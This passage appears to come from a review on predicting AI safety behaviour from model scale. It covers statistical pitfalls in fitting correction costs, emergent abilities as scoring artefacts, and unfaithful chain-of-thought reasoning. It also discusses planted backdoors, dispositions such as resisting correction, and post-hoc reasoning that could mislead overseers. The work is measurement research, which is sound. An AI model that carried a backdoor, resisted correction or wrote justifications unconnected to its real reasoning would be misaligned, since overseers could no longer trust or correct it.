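Here n is the average number of items per question, about 36, and ρ is the correlation between answers to items from the same question. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent items. The 2,000 items would be equivalent to about 440 independent items if ρ were 0.1, and only about 107 if it were 0.5. The standard error on a rate of 55% would rise from 1.1 percentage points to 2.4 or 4.8, while the gap between the target and the reference level is only five points. Even the corrected formulas need a reasonable number of clusters. *GYROval* cites a usual minimum of about 50, which this test barely exceeds, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that intervals for clustered questions can fail on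 small test sets.

Canale estimated how the choice of questions affects the exponent by redrawing the questions at random 400 times, with repeats allowed, and refitting each time. For sycophancy, the choice of questions alone gave the exponent a standard deviation of 0.18. Adding this to the variation between runs widens the registered interval from 0.52–1.27 to 0.30–1.49, and the questions contribute more of the final width than the runs do. Across the wider interval, a model ten times larger would cost between 2 and 31 times as much to correct.

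The pilot avoids the noise that comes from random sampling. Language models usually pick each word partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal on one attempt and a harmful reply on the next. According to *The Instability of Safety* (2025), testing each prompt only once misclassifies 7.6% of prompts. Canale instead reads the probability the model assigns to each answer letter, which involves no random choice. But the results may not carry over to free-form answers, which the pilot did not test.

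Changing the seed also doesn't repeat pretraining, because every 72B run starts from the same released model. Repeated pretraining runs are mostly available for small models. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten runs at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, varying the initial weights and the order of the training text.

Accuracy at a given size was mostly stable across runs, but individual answers varied more. The answers from two runs of the same size typically scored about 0.5 for agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Van der Wal and colleagues also found larger variation on tests of gender bias, which they attribute more to unreliable tests than to real differences between the models. Safety tests are often small, so they may have the same problem.

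Two of the 50 runs were clear outliers, with sudden spikes in training loss and drops in accuracy. Both were at 410 million parameters, the largest size. If outliers occurred at random, both would be at that size about 4% of the time, so two cases are only weak evidence that larger models are less stable. But someone who trained only one model of that size would have had a one in five chance of getting an outlier.

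### Costs that steepen with size

Even if all these sources of noise were negligible, a fit to small models could underestimate the cost for larger ones, because a sum of power laws with different exponents is not itself a power law. The cost of correcting a behaviour might include one part that grows slowly with model size and another that grows quickly. The slow part can make up most of the cost in small models, but the fast part's share increases with model size, so the curve bends upwards on logarithmic axes.

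Take an invented cost with two parts, where N is the size in billions of parameters:

F(N) = 10 × N^0.2 + N

The total is 9.2 at 0.5B and 21.8 at 7B, which gives a log-log slope of 0.33. Extending that line to 70B predicts a total of about 46. The true total is about 93, because the second part grows from 5% of it at 0.5B to 75% at 70B.

Canale proves that this always happens when positive power laws with different exponents add up. The local slope is the average of the exponents, each weighted by its part's share of the total. As the model grows, the parts with higher exponents make up more of the total, so the local slope can only rise. In the example it is 0.24 at 0.5B, 0.46 at 7B and 0.80 at 70B. Even a forecaster who knew the exact slope at 7B and extended it would predict only 62.

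The proof assumes that every part keeps following its power law, but real failures may not. If the second part in the example stopped growing at 20B, the total at 70B would be about 43, slightly less than the forecast of 46. A forecast from small models can also be too high if a kind of failure disappears above some size.

The trends for the pilot's other two corrections do seem to steepen. One correction reduces false answers on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, to at most 10%. The other reduces risky dispositions, such as choosing power or resisting correction, to at most 5%. The table gives the exponents, with 95% intervals where Canale reports them. The last column comes from fitting a curve instead of a straight line.

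| Sizes in the fit | False answers | Risky dispositions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B to 72B | −0.05 (−0.39 to 0.22) | 0.48 (0.36 to 0.60) |
| 3B to 72B | 0.18 | 0.71 (0.59 to 0.93) |
| 7B to 72B | 0.63 (0.07 to 1.19) | 0.59 (0.39 to 0.94) |
| Local slope at 72B, from a curve | 1.15 (0.04 to 2.34) | 0.99 (0.63 to 1.33) |

Under the registered rule, scaling helps for both behaviours, but the forecast depends heavily on which slope is used. For a model ten times the size of the largest one, the overall exponent for false answers predicts a slightly lower cost than at 72B, while the slope at 72B predicts a cost 14 times higher.

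A mixture of power laws is only one possible explanation for the rising exponent. The 0.5B model lost general ability during these corrections and met the target in one of its six runs. Its high cost flattens the fitted line, so removing it makes the line steeper whether or not the cost has several parts. Removing the 3B model as well lowers the dispositions exponent from 0.71 to 0.59, so the exponent doesn't rise steadily as smaller models are removed.

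Canale recommends reporting the local slope at the top of the range next to the overall exponent. That is sensible if the curve bends, but a single bad run can distort the top slope more than any other. The apparent curvature in sycophancy disappeared with three runs of the 72B model, which still has only one run each for false answers and dispositions.

### A different target and a second family

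The advantage of large models on false answers also depends on the target. Before correction, larger models give fewer false answers, and the largest start close to the 10% limit, so they need little correction. As a check, Canale replaced the fixed limit with a relative one, half of each run's starting rate. The exponent rose from 0.09 to 0.57, with an interval from 0.10 to 1.00, so the result became undetermined. (The fixed-limit exponent is 0.09 here instead of −0.05 because this check does not require a second checkpoint to confirm success.) A model a hundred times larger would take about 14 times as much to correct under the relative target, compared with 1.5 times under the fixed one. The dispositions exponent changed little, from 0.48 to 0.44.

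Both targets are reasonable. The first exponent matters to a developer who must bring a released model under a fixed limit, and the second to a researcher asking whether larger models unlearn errors more easily.

Canale published the protocol, code and decision rule before scoring any model on the test questions, so the test results could not influence those choices. But preregistration does not show that the registered target was the right one or that one run at 72B was enough. Canale added the two extra sycophancy runs after all the results were in, so the preprint lists them as a deviation and keeps the one-seed analysis as the official result. Adding runs only after a surprise can introduce bias, because misleading results that look normal are never rerun. Here the added runs only gave the 72B model the same three seeds as the other sizes.

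Canale also registered a replication on five Qwen3 base models from 0.6B to 14B. Scaling helped again for both behaviours, with an exponent of −0.53 for false answers and 0.30 for dispositions. The false-answer result held without the smallest model and under the relative target. But the replication reused the same questions, so it does little to test whether the results would hold for others. It also left out sycophancy, because only three of the five models passed a test of basic competence.

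For dispositions, the replication's result depends on its smallest model, a doubtful data point because the model lost ability during training and never met the target. Points at either end of a fitted line have high leverage on its slope. Without the smallest model, the exponent is 0.85, with a 95% interval from 0.52 to 1.20.

A run that never meets its target gives only a lower limit on the training required. Canale's fit can use such limits, but too many of them make estimation impossible. In the pilot's last experiment, five instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models from 0.5B to 14B had a planted backdoor, a hidden response to a trigger phrase. Training on 128 to 256 examples that included the trigger removed the backdoor at every size. When the examples lacked the trigger, the backdoor survived 4,096 of them at every size except 3B, so Canale could not estimate an exponent.

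## Sudden jumps that depend on the scoring rule: arithmetic in GPT-3

In Canale's sycophancy runs, a fixed pass mark could turn a difference of a point or two into a many-fold difference in cost. Scoring rules can similarly distort a trend, making an ability that improves gradually seem to appear suddenly. The best-known examples come from GPT-3, a family of language models that OpenAI released in 2020.

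*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". The score stays close to random guessing up to some model size and then rises well above it. In the paper's list, GPT-3 could add and subtract three-digit numbers starting at 13B parameters, but four- and five-digit numbers only at 175B. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test, models of about 10B or smaller did no better than guessing, while models of 70B to 280B did much better.

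By this definition, nobody can predict an emergent ability by extrapolating from smaller models. Wei and colleagues warned that risks might emerge in the same way, possibly including backdoor vulnerabilities, inadvertent deception and harmful content. If they are right, a safety researcher could measure several small models perfectly and still not foresee a risk that appears in a larger one.

### How gradual progress produces a jump

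Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, offered another explanation. Suppose a correct answer has L tokens, and a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that the whole answer is right is then

P(whole answer right) = p × p × … × p = p^L

If a model gets each of an answer's L tokens right independently with probability p, its average exact-match score is p^L, because an answer earns a point only when every token is right. The same answers can also be scored by edit distance, the number of tokens to add, delete or change to correct an answer. The average edit distance is about L × (1 − p), which falls linearly as p rises.

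The table shows both scores for a ten-token answer. The models are from an invented family in which p is 0.5 at 1B parameters and the loss on each token, −log p, follows a power law in model size with an exponent of −0.5.

| Size | Chance that each token is right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.50 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 10B | 0.80 | 2 | 0.11 |
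| 43B | 0.90 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 183B | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.60 |

From 1B to 10B, the model's errors fall from 5 to 2, but its exact-match score rises by only 11 points. From 10B to 183B, errors fall from 2 to 0.5, and the score rises by 49 points. The score rises more in the second step because p^L gets steeper as p increases. One more percentage point of p adds 0.02 points to the exact-match score when p is 0.5, and 3.9 points when p is 0.9.

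A small test makes the jump look even sharper. At a true success rate of 0.001, a model fails every item on a 100-item test about 90% of the time (0.999 to the power of 100). The chart then shows zero at 1B, and the ability seems absent. A researcher would need about 3,000 items for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. The smallest nonzero rate that a test of n items can show is 1/n, a limit that Schaeffer and colleagues call the test's resolution.

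With enough test items, the exact-match score would be as predictable as the edit distance. The score is p^L, so −log(exact-match score) = L × (−log p). In this example, −log(exact-match score) is therefore a power law of model size with the same exponent as the loss per token.

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption is false. A forgotten carry, for example, can make two digits of a sum wrong at once. When errors cluster in the same answers, more answers are entirely correct than independence would predict, so p^L underestimates the exact-match score.

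### Three tests of the explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested this on GPT-3, using the four sizes that OpenAI offered to the public in March 2023: 350M, 1.3B, 6.7B and 175B. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers. On answers of four or five digits, performance jumped suddenly with model size when scored by exact match, but improved smoothly when the same outputs were scored by edit distance. When they generated more test items, all four models scored above chance even on exact match, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^L predicts.

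Four points are limited evidence that a curve is smooth, and there is no data between the largest model and the next one, which is 26 times smaller. The small models' successes on a larger test are better evidence, since they show directly that the ability was weak rather than absent.

Schaeffer and colleagues also surveyed BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. They reasoned that if abilities really appear abruptly, the jumps should show up under any sensible scoring rule. They measured how much of each change across model sizes came in one step, and found possible jumps under at most 5 of the 39 scoring rules. More than 92% of the emergent abilities in a list Wei had compiled by hand appeared under just two rules, exact match and multiple-choice grade. Multiple-choice grade gives a point if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option.

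That percentage is weaker evidence if most tasks use those two rules anyway. Schaeffer and colleagues also ran a more direct check on LaMDA, a family of Google models. They took tasks on which LaMDA's performance jumped under multiple-choice grade and rescored them with the Brier score, the squared gap between the model's probabilities and the correct answer, and the jumps disappeared.

Some jumps in BIG-Bench may be due to chance. With at least 220 tasks, about 40 scores per task and about ten model families, there are some 88,000 combinations to search, so even a rare chance jump would turn up somewhere. Schaeffer and colleagues put the number of combinations at around a million.

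Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately produced jumps in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of them. In networks that compressed and rebuilt photographs, the average error fell smoothly with size, but the share of photographs with an error below a chosen cutoff rose suddenly. Networks that labelled handwritten characters improved gradually when scored on single characters, but abruptly when they had to label several in a row correctly. These experiments show that a scoring rule alone can create a jump, but not that it created any particular jump in a language model.

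The claim became more modest during 2023. The preprint called the choice of score "likely wholly responsible" for emergent abilities. The conference version calls it possibly responsible for some of them and adds that language models may still have real ones.

### From a smooth score to a forecast

People often care about exact success, because a sum with one wrong digit is wrong and a program with one wrong symbol may not run. A smooth curve for edit distance helps forecasters predict exact success only if they can convert one measure into the other, and that conversion depends on how the errors are spread.

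Suppose a model averages two wrong tokens per ten-token answer. If its errors are independent, about 11% of its answers are perfect. If a fifth of its answers are entirely wrong and the rest have no errors, 80% are perfect. If every answer contains exactly two errors, none are perfect. Somebody who predicted a larger model's edit distance perfectly could therefore still be wrong about its exact-match score by tens of percentage points.

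Wei and colleagues had already suggested that exact match might disguise gradual progress. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the probability small models assigned to the correct answer rose steadily with model size, while their scores stayed near chance. But this trend did not show at what size the scores would start to rise. They also noted that many jumps occurred on classification tasks, where partial credit is not the issue.

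In a multiple-choice test the model only picks an option, so errors can't accumulate over a long answer. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) looked for another reason these scores are hard to predict. They traced the calculation of each score step by step, using five model families and twelve benchmarks.

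The calculation begins with the probability the model gives the correct answer, out of everything it could write. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the logarithm of this probability had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute on about 90% of the questions. Only 40% of the questions had such a high correlation after the probability was divided by the total for all the listed options. Converting the result into a Brier score made little difference, but scoring answers as right or wrong lowered the correlations again.

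To forecast a multiple-choice score, a forecaster has to predict the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the correct one. Suppose that in a larger model the probability of the correct option rises from 0.02 to 0.04, but the probability of a wrong option rises from 0.01 to 0.05. The correct answer is now twice as likely, yet the model gets the question wrong. This qualifies the 2023 paper's advice to use the Brier score to make progress predictable. The correlations are for single questions, so the average over a whole test may be steadier. Many safety tests also compare listed answers, including the sycophancy test in Canale's pilot.

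Later work gives little reason to expect a better score to solve the problem everywhere. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) re-examined 46 tasks and found smooth, predictable improvement on 18 of them, or 39%. The others included tasks with noisy results, no trend, a decline or a sudden rise. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) also describes extrapolation as difficult, even with carefully constructed scores. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that pooling easy and hard questions can produce a threshold that neither group has by itself. A later section on the Inverse Scaling Prize discusses curves that turn in opposite directions and add up to a jump.

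### Thresholds in pretraining loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) gave the most direct reply to the claim that emergence is a mirage in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They plotted test scores against pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token of its training text, instead of model size. They trained models with 1.5B, 6B and 32B parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens and tested them repeatedly during training. Models with the same loss scored about the same on all 12 tests, regardless of size.

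Scores improved steadily from the start on eight of the tests. On the other four, models of all three sizes scored at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved. These four were two exams, MMLU and its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and two sets of school mathematics problems, one in English and one in Chinese.

To test whether the scoring rule caused the threshold, Du and colleagues rescored the two examinations with the probability of the correct option and with the Brier score, and the threshold remained. The Brier score improved a little before the threshold, but they argue that this was not progress. On a test with four options, a model that always puts all its probability on A has an average Brier score of 1.5, and a model that always gives each option a probability of a quarter has a score of 0.75. Neither model has learned anything about the questions, so only a score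 below 0.75 counts as progress. Du and colleagues applied the same standard to the LaMDA results and concluded that only the largest model had done better than chance, but this conclusion depends on their guess about how the 2023 paper had scaled the scores.

The evidence for a threshold is good on the examinations and weaker on the mathematics problems, which were scored only by exact match. Their solutions have many steps, and p^L predicts a long flat stretch for such answers. Even on the examinations, the curve bends at the threshold and then climbs gradually, without a sudden jump.

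A bend is enough to defeat extrapolation, however. If loss falls with size as L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α, where L∞ is the loss that remains however large the model becomes, then a model reaches the threshold loss η at the size

N = N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

A forecaster who knew η could calculate this size from small models, but η can be observed only after some model has crossed it. Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models, from 300M to 6B, on 33 to 500 billion tokens each. Adding more models does not help to locate η if they all score close to chance, as these did on the four late-starting tests.

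Loss is also a better guide than parameter count when training methods differ. Wei and colleagues list 14 BIG-Bench tasks on which PaLM, another Google model family, beat chance at 62B parameters, while LaMDA (137B) and GPT-3 (175B) did not. But loss values depend on the text and the tokenizer, so researchers cannot directly compare values from different training sets. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites newer evidence that loss keeps tracking ability across changes of size, architecture and even tokenizer, provided the training data stay the same.

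*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, concludes that the choice of score explains some reported jumps, but that others also appear in continuous scores, in the loss on individual examples and in a model's internal activity. For example, *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in several continuous measures of a small model's text during training. Much of this evidence comes from single training runs. It shows that models can change abruptly, but it is less informative about whether a trend across finished models of different sizes will break.

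### When a jump is a change in the odds

With one training run per size, a jump can also come from the random seed. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Rosie Zhao, Tian Qin and colleagues trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, with 200 seeds at every size. At many sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one that had learned a general method and one that had not, with few runs in between.

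As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result switched suddenly from failure to success. The scoring rule did not cause this switch, because the runs still fell into two groups when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token in each answer.

Suppose, for example, that a run has a 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% chance of succeeding at five sizes. A researcher who trains one model at each size and charts the results will see a single clean jump from failure to success 57% of the time. The jump could come after any of the first four sizes, but the researcher would probably mistake its position for a property of the ability. In most of the remaining cases, the results switch back and forth between success and failure.

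Zhao and colleagues did find one abrupt change in the underlying odds of success. No run succeeded below a minimum capacity, which was three layers in one series of experiments. Some runs succeeded as soon as models reached that minimum, well before most runs did. A small model could therefore be able to learn a dangerous skill even though the one released version lacks it. If one run in ten succeeds at a given size, three runs would all fail 73% of the time.

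The evidence from real language models is less direct, because training them from scratch hundreds of times costs too much. Zhao and colleagues reset the upper part of Qwen2.5-0.5B 80 times and retrained it on news text mixed with 10% MMLU questions. Some of the models scored near 0% because they didn't produce valid answers to the multiple-choice questions. The others gave valid answers and scored 25%, the level of guessing, or more. With the 1.5B model, all the runs scored around the level of guessing or higher. So part of what looks like a sudden gain in knowledge on MMLU may be a model learning to answer in the required format, which is a real but less alarming change.

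### Reading a zero on a harmful task

Many dangerous tasks consist of several steps that must all succeed, so the same mathematics applies to them. If a model completes each of k steps with probability q, it completes the whole task with probability q^k. Take a cyberattack with eight steps, and three small models that succeed at each step 30%, 40% and 50% of the time. Their chances of completing the attack are 0.007%, 0.07% and 0.4%. If a researcher lets each model try 100 times, there is a 63% chance of recording zero successes at all three sizes. A larger model that succeeds at each step 80% of the time would complete 17% of its attacks, and one at 90% would complete 43%. (Success at each step probably rises with general ability, a complication that the next section takes up.)

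Three zeros therefore don't show that the trend is flat. They can't be included in a power-law fit, because zero has no logarithm, and if the researcher replaced them with a small number, the choice of number would determine the slope. A zero is better treated as an upper limit on the true success rate. If n independent attempts all fail, the 95% upper limit is about 3/n, or 3% for 100 attempts. In an eight-step attack, a 3% success rate corresponds to 64% at each step, so a model could be fairly good at every step and still score zero.

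GPT-3's developers were too pessimistic about a task on which larger models had not improved. On Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 did no better than chance even at 175B parameters when given one example. Its developers suggested that the architecture or training objective might be to blame. Wei and colleagues note that PaLM later beat chance at 540B parameters without the major architectural changes GPT-3's developers had proposed.

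Researchers can get more information by testing each step separately, starting the model from a correct version of the earlier steps. They should then look at the weakest step as well as the average. If a model succeeds at seven steps 90% of the time and at the eighth 1% of the time, its average is 79%. Raising that average to the eighth power predicts that 15% of attacks will succeed, but the true figure is 0.5%. Retries can make the forecast too low. A model that succeeds at each step half the time, but notices its failures and can retry each failed step once, completes the whole task in 10% of attempts instead of 0.4%.

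*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes two other methods for dealing with the flat part of the curve. PassUntil estimates a model's chance of solving each problem much more finely than an ordinary test does. At a true rate of 0.1%, a model needs about 1,000 attempts on average to succeed once, which takes a lot of compute but gives the researcher a number to extrapolate. The other method fine-tunes small models on the task so that the ability appears at a smaller size, then uses the shift to estimate the size at which it would appear without fine-tuning. Neither method can recover a rate that is truly zero, as it was for Zhao and colleagues' models below the minimum capacity.

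## When a safety score moves with ability: the faithfulness of written reasoning

A model that gets better at each step of a cyberattack has usually got better at most other things too. Many safety scores also move with general ability, so a trend in such a score across model sizes may have little to do with safety itself. One well-studied example is faithfulness, which is whether the reasoning a model writes down is the reasoning that produced its answer.

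Chain-of-thought reasoning is the step-by-step working that a language model writes before its final answer. People overseeing a model would like to check it for signs of mistakes or bad intentions, but that helps only if the working is faithful, meaning it accurately represents how the model reached its answer. A model could instead settle on an answer and then write a plausible justification for it, which is called post-hoc reasoning.

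### Reading faithfulness from changed answers

Researchers can't yet observe a model's real reasoning directly, so they look for indirect signs. At Anthropic, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested a 175B model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They cut the model's reasoning short, or inserted a mistake and let the model continue, and recorded how often the final answer changed. If the answer stays the same despite these changes, the reasoning was probably post-hoc. The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions.

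To compare model sizes, Lanham and colleagues used a version of the test that needed less computation. They asked each question once with reasoning and once without, and treated a higher rate of matching answers as a sign of less faithful reasoning. They tested models from 810 million to 175 billion parameters, all trained to be helpful assistants. On seven of the eight question sets, the 13B model changed its answer more often than the 175B model did, and on six it was the most faithful size. On most sets, faithfulness fell steadily from 13B to 175B. Lanham and colleagues concluded that only models of a certain ability, "but no higher", seem to reason faithfully on a given task.

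For a safety researcher this is an alarming trend, because it implies that written reasoning will become less useful for oversight as models grow. But there were already signs that the score depended on ability. On addition problems, answers matched more often in larger models, and also more often on easier sums at the same model size. The results for the 175B model follow the same pattern. Its accuracy without any reasoning ranged from 28% on the algebra problems to 96% on the easiest science questions, and across the eight sets this accuracy has a correlation of −0.94 with how much cutting the reasoning short mattered. (The correlation is calculated here from their published table.)

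### The same test on open models

Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the size comparison on openly available models. They used three sizes of Llama 2, six sizes of preference-trained Pythia, and the FLAN-T5 family. The Pythia models gave a V-shaped curve like Anthropic's, but with the turning point at about 1B instead of 13B. In Llama 2, answers already matched more often as models grew from 7B upwards. FLAN-T5 showed no clear trend on its own.

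Small models often pick the same letter regardless of the question. A model that can't answer the questions may pick (A) every time, with or without reasoning, and would then score as completely unfaithful. One of the question sets, TruthfulQA, always listed the correct answer as (A). The smallest Pythia model, with 70 million parameters, scored 100% on it without reasoning, and 26% once the options were in random order.

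As one check for this bias, Bentham and colleagues reordered the options between the two attempts, so that favouring one letter no longer produced a match. The table gives their results on ARC Challenge, whose questions have four options. The accuracy figures come from the reordered test.

| Model | Answers match, same order | Answers match, different order | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
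| Pythia 70M | 99.8% | 23.0% | 26.2% |
| Pythia 160M | 99.4% | 22.8% | 25.1% |
| Pythia 410M | 84.0% | 24.6% | 23.4% |
| Pythia 1B | 38.2% | 22.8% | 25.4% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 32.4% | 25.0% | 26.3% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 32.2% | 22.0% | 28.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 65.1% | 52.1% | 54.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 68.6% | 62.5% | 65.4% |
| Llama 2 70B | 76.8% | 75.2% | 77.0% |

With the options in the same order, the six Pythia results fall at every step, from 99.8% to 32.2%. By the earlier calculation, six results of pure noise would rise or fall steadily only once in 360 times, so the trend is real, but it isn't a trend in faithfulness. All six models are guessing, and the strength of their preference for one letter changes with size. More sizes or more seeds would only have made the wrong conclusion seem better supported.

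When the options are reordered, the Pythia trend disappears and the Llama 2 trend becomes steeper. But in every row, the rate of matching answers now differs from accuracy by no more than about six percentage points, and for Llama 2 by no more than three.

In their main correction, Bentham and colleagues divide the rate of matching answers by the rate at which a model picks the same letter when the options are shuffled. Before this correction, accuracy accounted for 2.5% of the variation in the score across models and question sets (R² = 0.025). Afterwards it accounted for 74%, with more accurate models scoring as less faithful.

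### A guesser and an expert

A small invented example shows why this happens. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share k of four-option questions and gets those right with or without reasoning. On the rest it guesses evenly, and guesses afresh on each attempt. Then

accuracy = k + (1 − k)/4

rate of matching answers = k + (1 − k)/4

The two are identical because a guess has a one in four chance of being right and the same chance of matching another guess.

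Take two such models, a guesser that guesses on every question and an expert that answers 80% of questions correctly and guesses on the rest. Assume that both always take their final answer from their reasoning when they write it out. The guesser's answers match 25% of the time and the expert's 85% of the time, so the expert looks far less faithful even though both models use their reasoning in the same way. A third model that always picks (A), regardless of the question, would have answers that match 100% of the time.

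Dividing by the same-letter rate gives both guessers a corrected score of 1. The rate is 1 for the guesser that always picks (A) and 0.25 for the one that guesses evenly. The expert's rate is also 0.25, because a shuffle leaves the correct answer on the same letter one time in four, and its corrected score is 3.4. For models that guess evenly, the corrected score is exactly four times accuracy, so the correction removes the letter bias and leaves a measure of ability.

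In real models, the score sometimes reflects something other than ability. On the algebra problems, which have five options, Llama 2 70B scored 22.8% without reasoning and 38.2% with it when the options were reordered. Its answers with and without reasoning matched only 24.4% of the time, well below its accuracy with reasoning. The reasoning clearly affected the answers, but the rise in accuracy shows that just as well as the matching rate does.

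Lanham and colleagues could still be right that larger models depend less on their written reasoning. If a model can answer a question without reasoning, the written steps may not have produced its answer. The disagreement is over whether that makes the steps unfaithful. Someone who knows that 7 × 8 is 56 can still write an honest explanation of why, and Lanham and colleagues note that post-hoc reasoning can be faithful. Bentham and colleagues object that, on this measure, a more accurate model would automatically count as less faithful. They also couldn't test Anthropic's models, so they don't know whether a tendency to pick the same answer letter caused the left-hand side of the original V-shaped curve.

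Later results don't settle how faithfulness changes with size. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) cites work that found larger models generally more faithful, and reports that models trained to reason at length are usually more faithful than others. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* used a different test, based on pairs of questions, and found unfaithful answers on 16.3% of pairs for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 7.0% for ChatGPT-4o and 5.3% for DeepSeek R1. These models come from three developers, so we can't attribute the differences between them to size. Accuracy also remains a problem for automatic metrics. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) reports that using them to detect unfaithful reasoning fails where models are wrong.

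### Splitting safe robot plans into two parts

Sometimes researchers can measure ability and safety separately, as *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* did for robot plans. In one task, a robot must put down a knife while a child is nearby. Leaving it on the table or putting it in a closed drawer would achieve the goal, but only the drawer is safe. The model has to notice the danger itself. A program checks each plan against fixed rules, so the results don't depend on another model's judgement.

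The study reports three rates. Feasibility is the share of tasks for which the plan works, whether or not it is safe. Safety is the share for which the plan both works and avoids danger. Safety intention is the share for which the plan avoids danger, whether or not it would work. Across the 18 open models, feasibility rose by 26.8 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size, safety by 12.0 points, and safety intention by only 4.5.

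Safety is roughly the product of the other two:

safety ≈ feasibility × safety intention

From Llama 3.2 3B to Llama 3.1 405B, feasibility rose from 0.5% to 52.5% and safety intention from 41.4% to 52.0%. Their product rose from 0.2% to 27.3%. If safety intention had stayed at 41.4%, the product would still have reached 21.7%, so about four fifths of the apparent gain in safety comes from better planning.

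Subtracting the safety slope from the feasibility slope shows that the share of plans that work but are dangerous rose by 14.8 points per tenfold increase in model size, faster than the share of safe plans. A chart of the safety rate alone would show steady improvement but not the faster growth in dangerous plans that a robot could carry out.

The split also changes the forecast, because feasibility can't exceed 100%. Once nearly every plan works, safety can improve only as fast as safety intention, which at the current slopes is 4.5 points per tenfold increase in model size instead of 12. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, an open model, produced workable plans for 99.3% of tasks with reasoning switched on, but only 56.7% of those plans were safe. Three proprietary reasoning models had safety intention of 71% to 81%, compared with 38% to 57% for the open models, so something other than size seems to matter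 a lot.

The product fits all 23 models in the study with an R² of 0.99, but this is less impressive than it sounds because both sides of the equation are close to zero when almost no plans work and close to safety intention when almost all do. In between, the product is a few points too high. The feasibility slope is also uncertain. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, at 671B, is among the largest models in the fit and has high leverage on the slope. Switching on reasoning raised its feasibility by 47.8 points, so some of the slope's 26.8 points probably reflects reasoning instead of size.

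### A share that rises while both its parts fall

Another way to adjust for ability is to divide by it. The robot study also reports safety precision, the share of workable plans that are safe. This measure is sensible but very noisy for weak models. Llama 3.2 3B produced workable plans for 0.5% of 1,044 tasks, or about five plans, so if one more of them were safe, its precision would rise by 20 points. The smallest model in a family often has the fewest successes to divide by, and it is at the end of the trend line, where noise can have a large effect on the slope.

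Ratios can also mislead when the data are perfect. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether the failures of more capable models will look like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal or like erratic accidents. They asked models the same question at least 30 times and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

A model has high bias when it keeps choosing the same wrong answer and high variance when its answers are inconsistent. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error.

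To test the effect of size, Hägele and colleagues used Qwen3 models of up to 32B parameters on MMLU questions, grouped by how long the 32B model reasoned about them. Larger models made fewer errors in every group. Error-incoherence fell with size on the easy questions, but on the hardest ones it stayed level or rose, a trend they describe as noisy. It rose because bias fell faster than variance.

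The table uses an invented model family with perfectly regular trends to show what such a rise means. Bias² falls with an exponent of −0.5, and variance falls with an exponent of −0.25.

| Size | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 40% |
| 16B | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 57% |
| 256B | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 73% |

Error-incoherence, the share of error due to variance, rises from 40% to 73% even though variance falls by three quarters. The share rises whenever variance falls proportionally more slowly than bias, however quickly both fall. Somebody who heard only that larger models are "more incoherent" might expect more erratic failures from them, but the larger models in this family have far fewer.

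Hägele and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that a model can have lower error and higher error-incoherence. Their ratio suits their question of what kind of failure to expect when a model fails. But a company that wants to know how many accidents to expect needs the variance itself.

A share, like any percentage, is also awkward to extrapolate, and here variance divided by bias² is easier. In the invented family, this ratio doubles with every sixteenfold increase in size, from 0.67 to 1.33 to 2.67, so it forms a straight line on logarithmic axes.

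### Correcting for ability with a handful of sizes

The simplest remedy is to report the parts alongside the combined score, which works well when each part can be measured, as feasibility and safety intention can. Faithfulness can't be measured separately in this way, because nobody has an independent record of how the model reached its answer. Researchers can still report accuracy with and without reasoning alongside the rate of matching answers. They could also compare models of different sizes at equal accuracy, for example by giving larger models longer sums.

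Most safety benchmarks can't be separated from ability so neatly, but researchers can check how closely the scores follow ability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) did this for dozens of models. They combined 12 general benchmarks into one capability score, using the single direction along which the models differed most, and correlated that score with each safety benchmark across the models.

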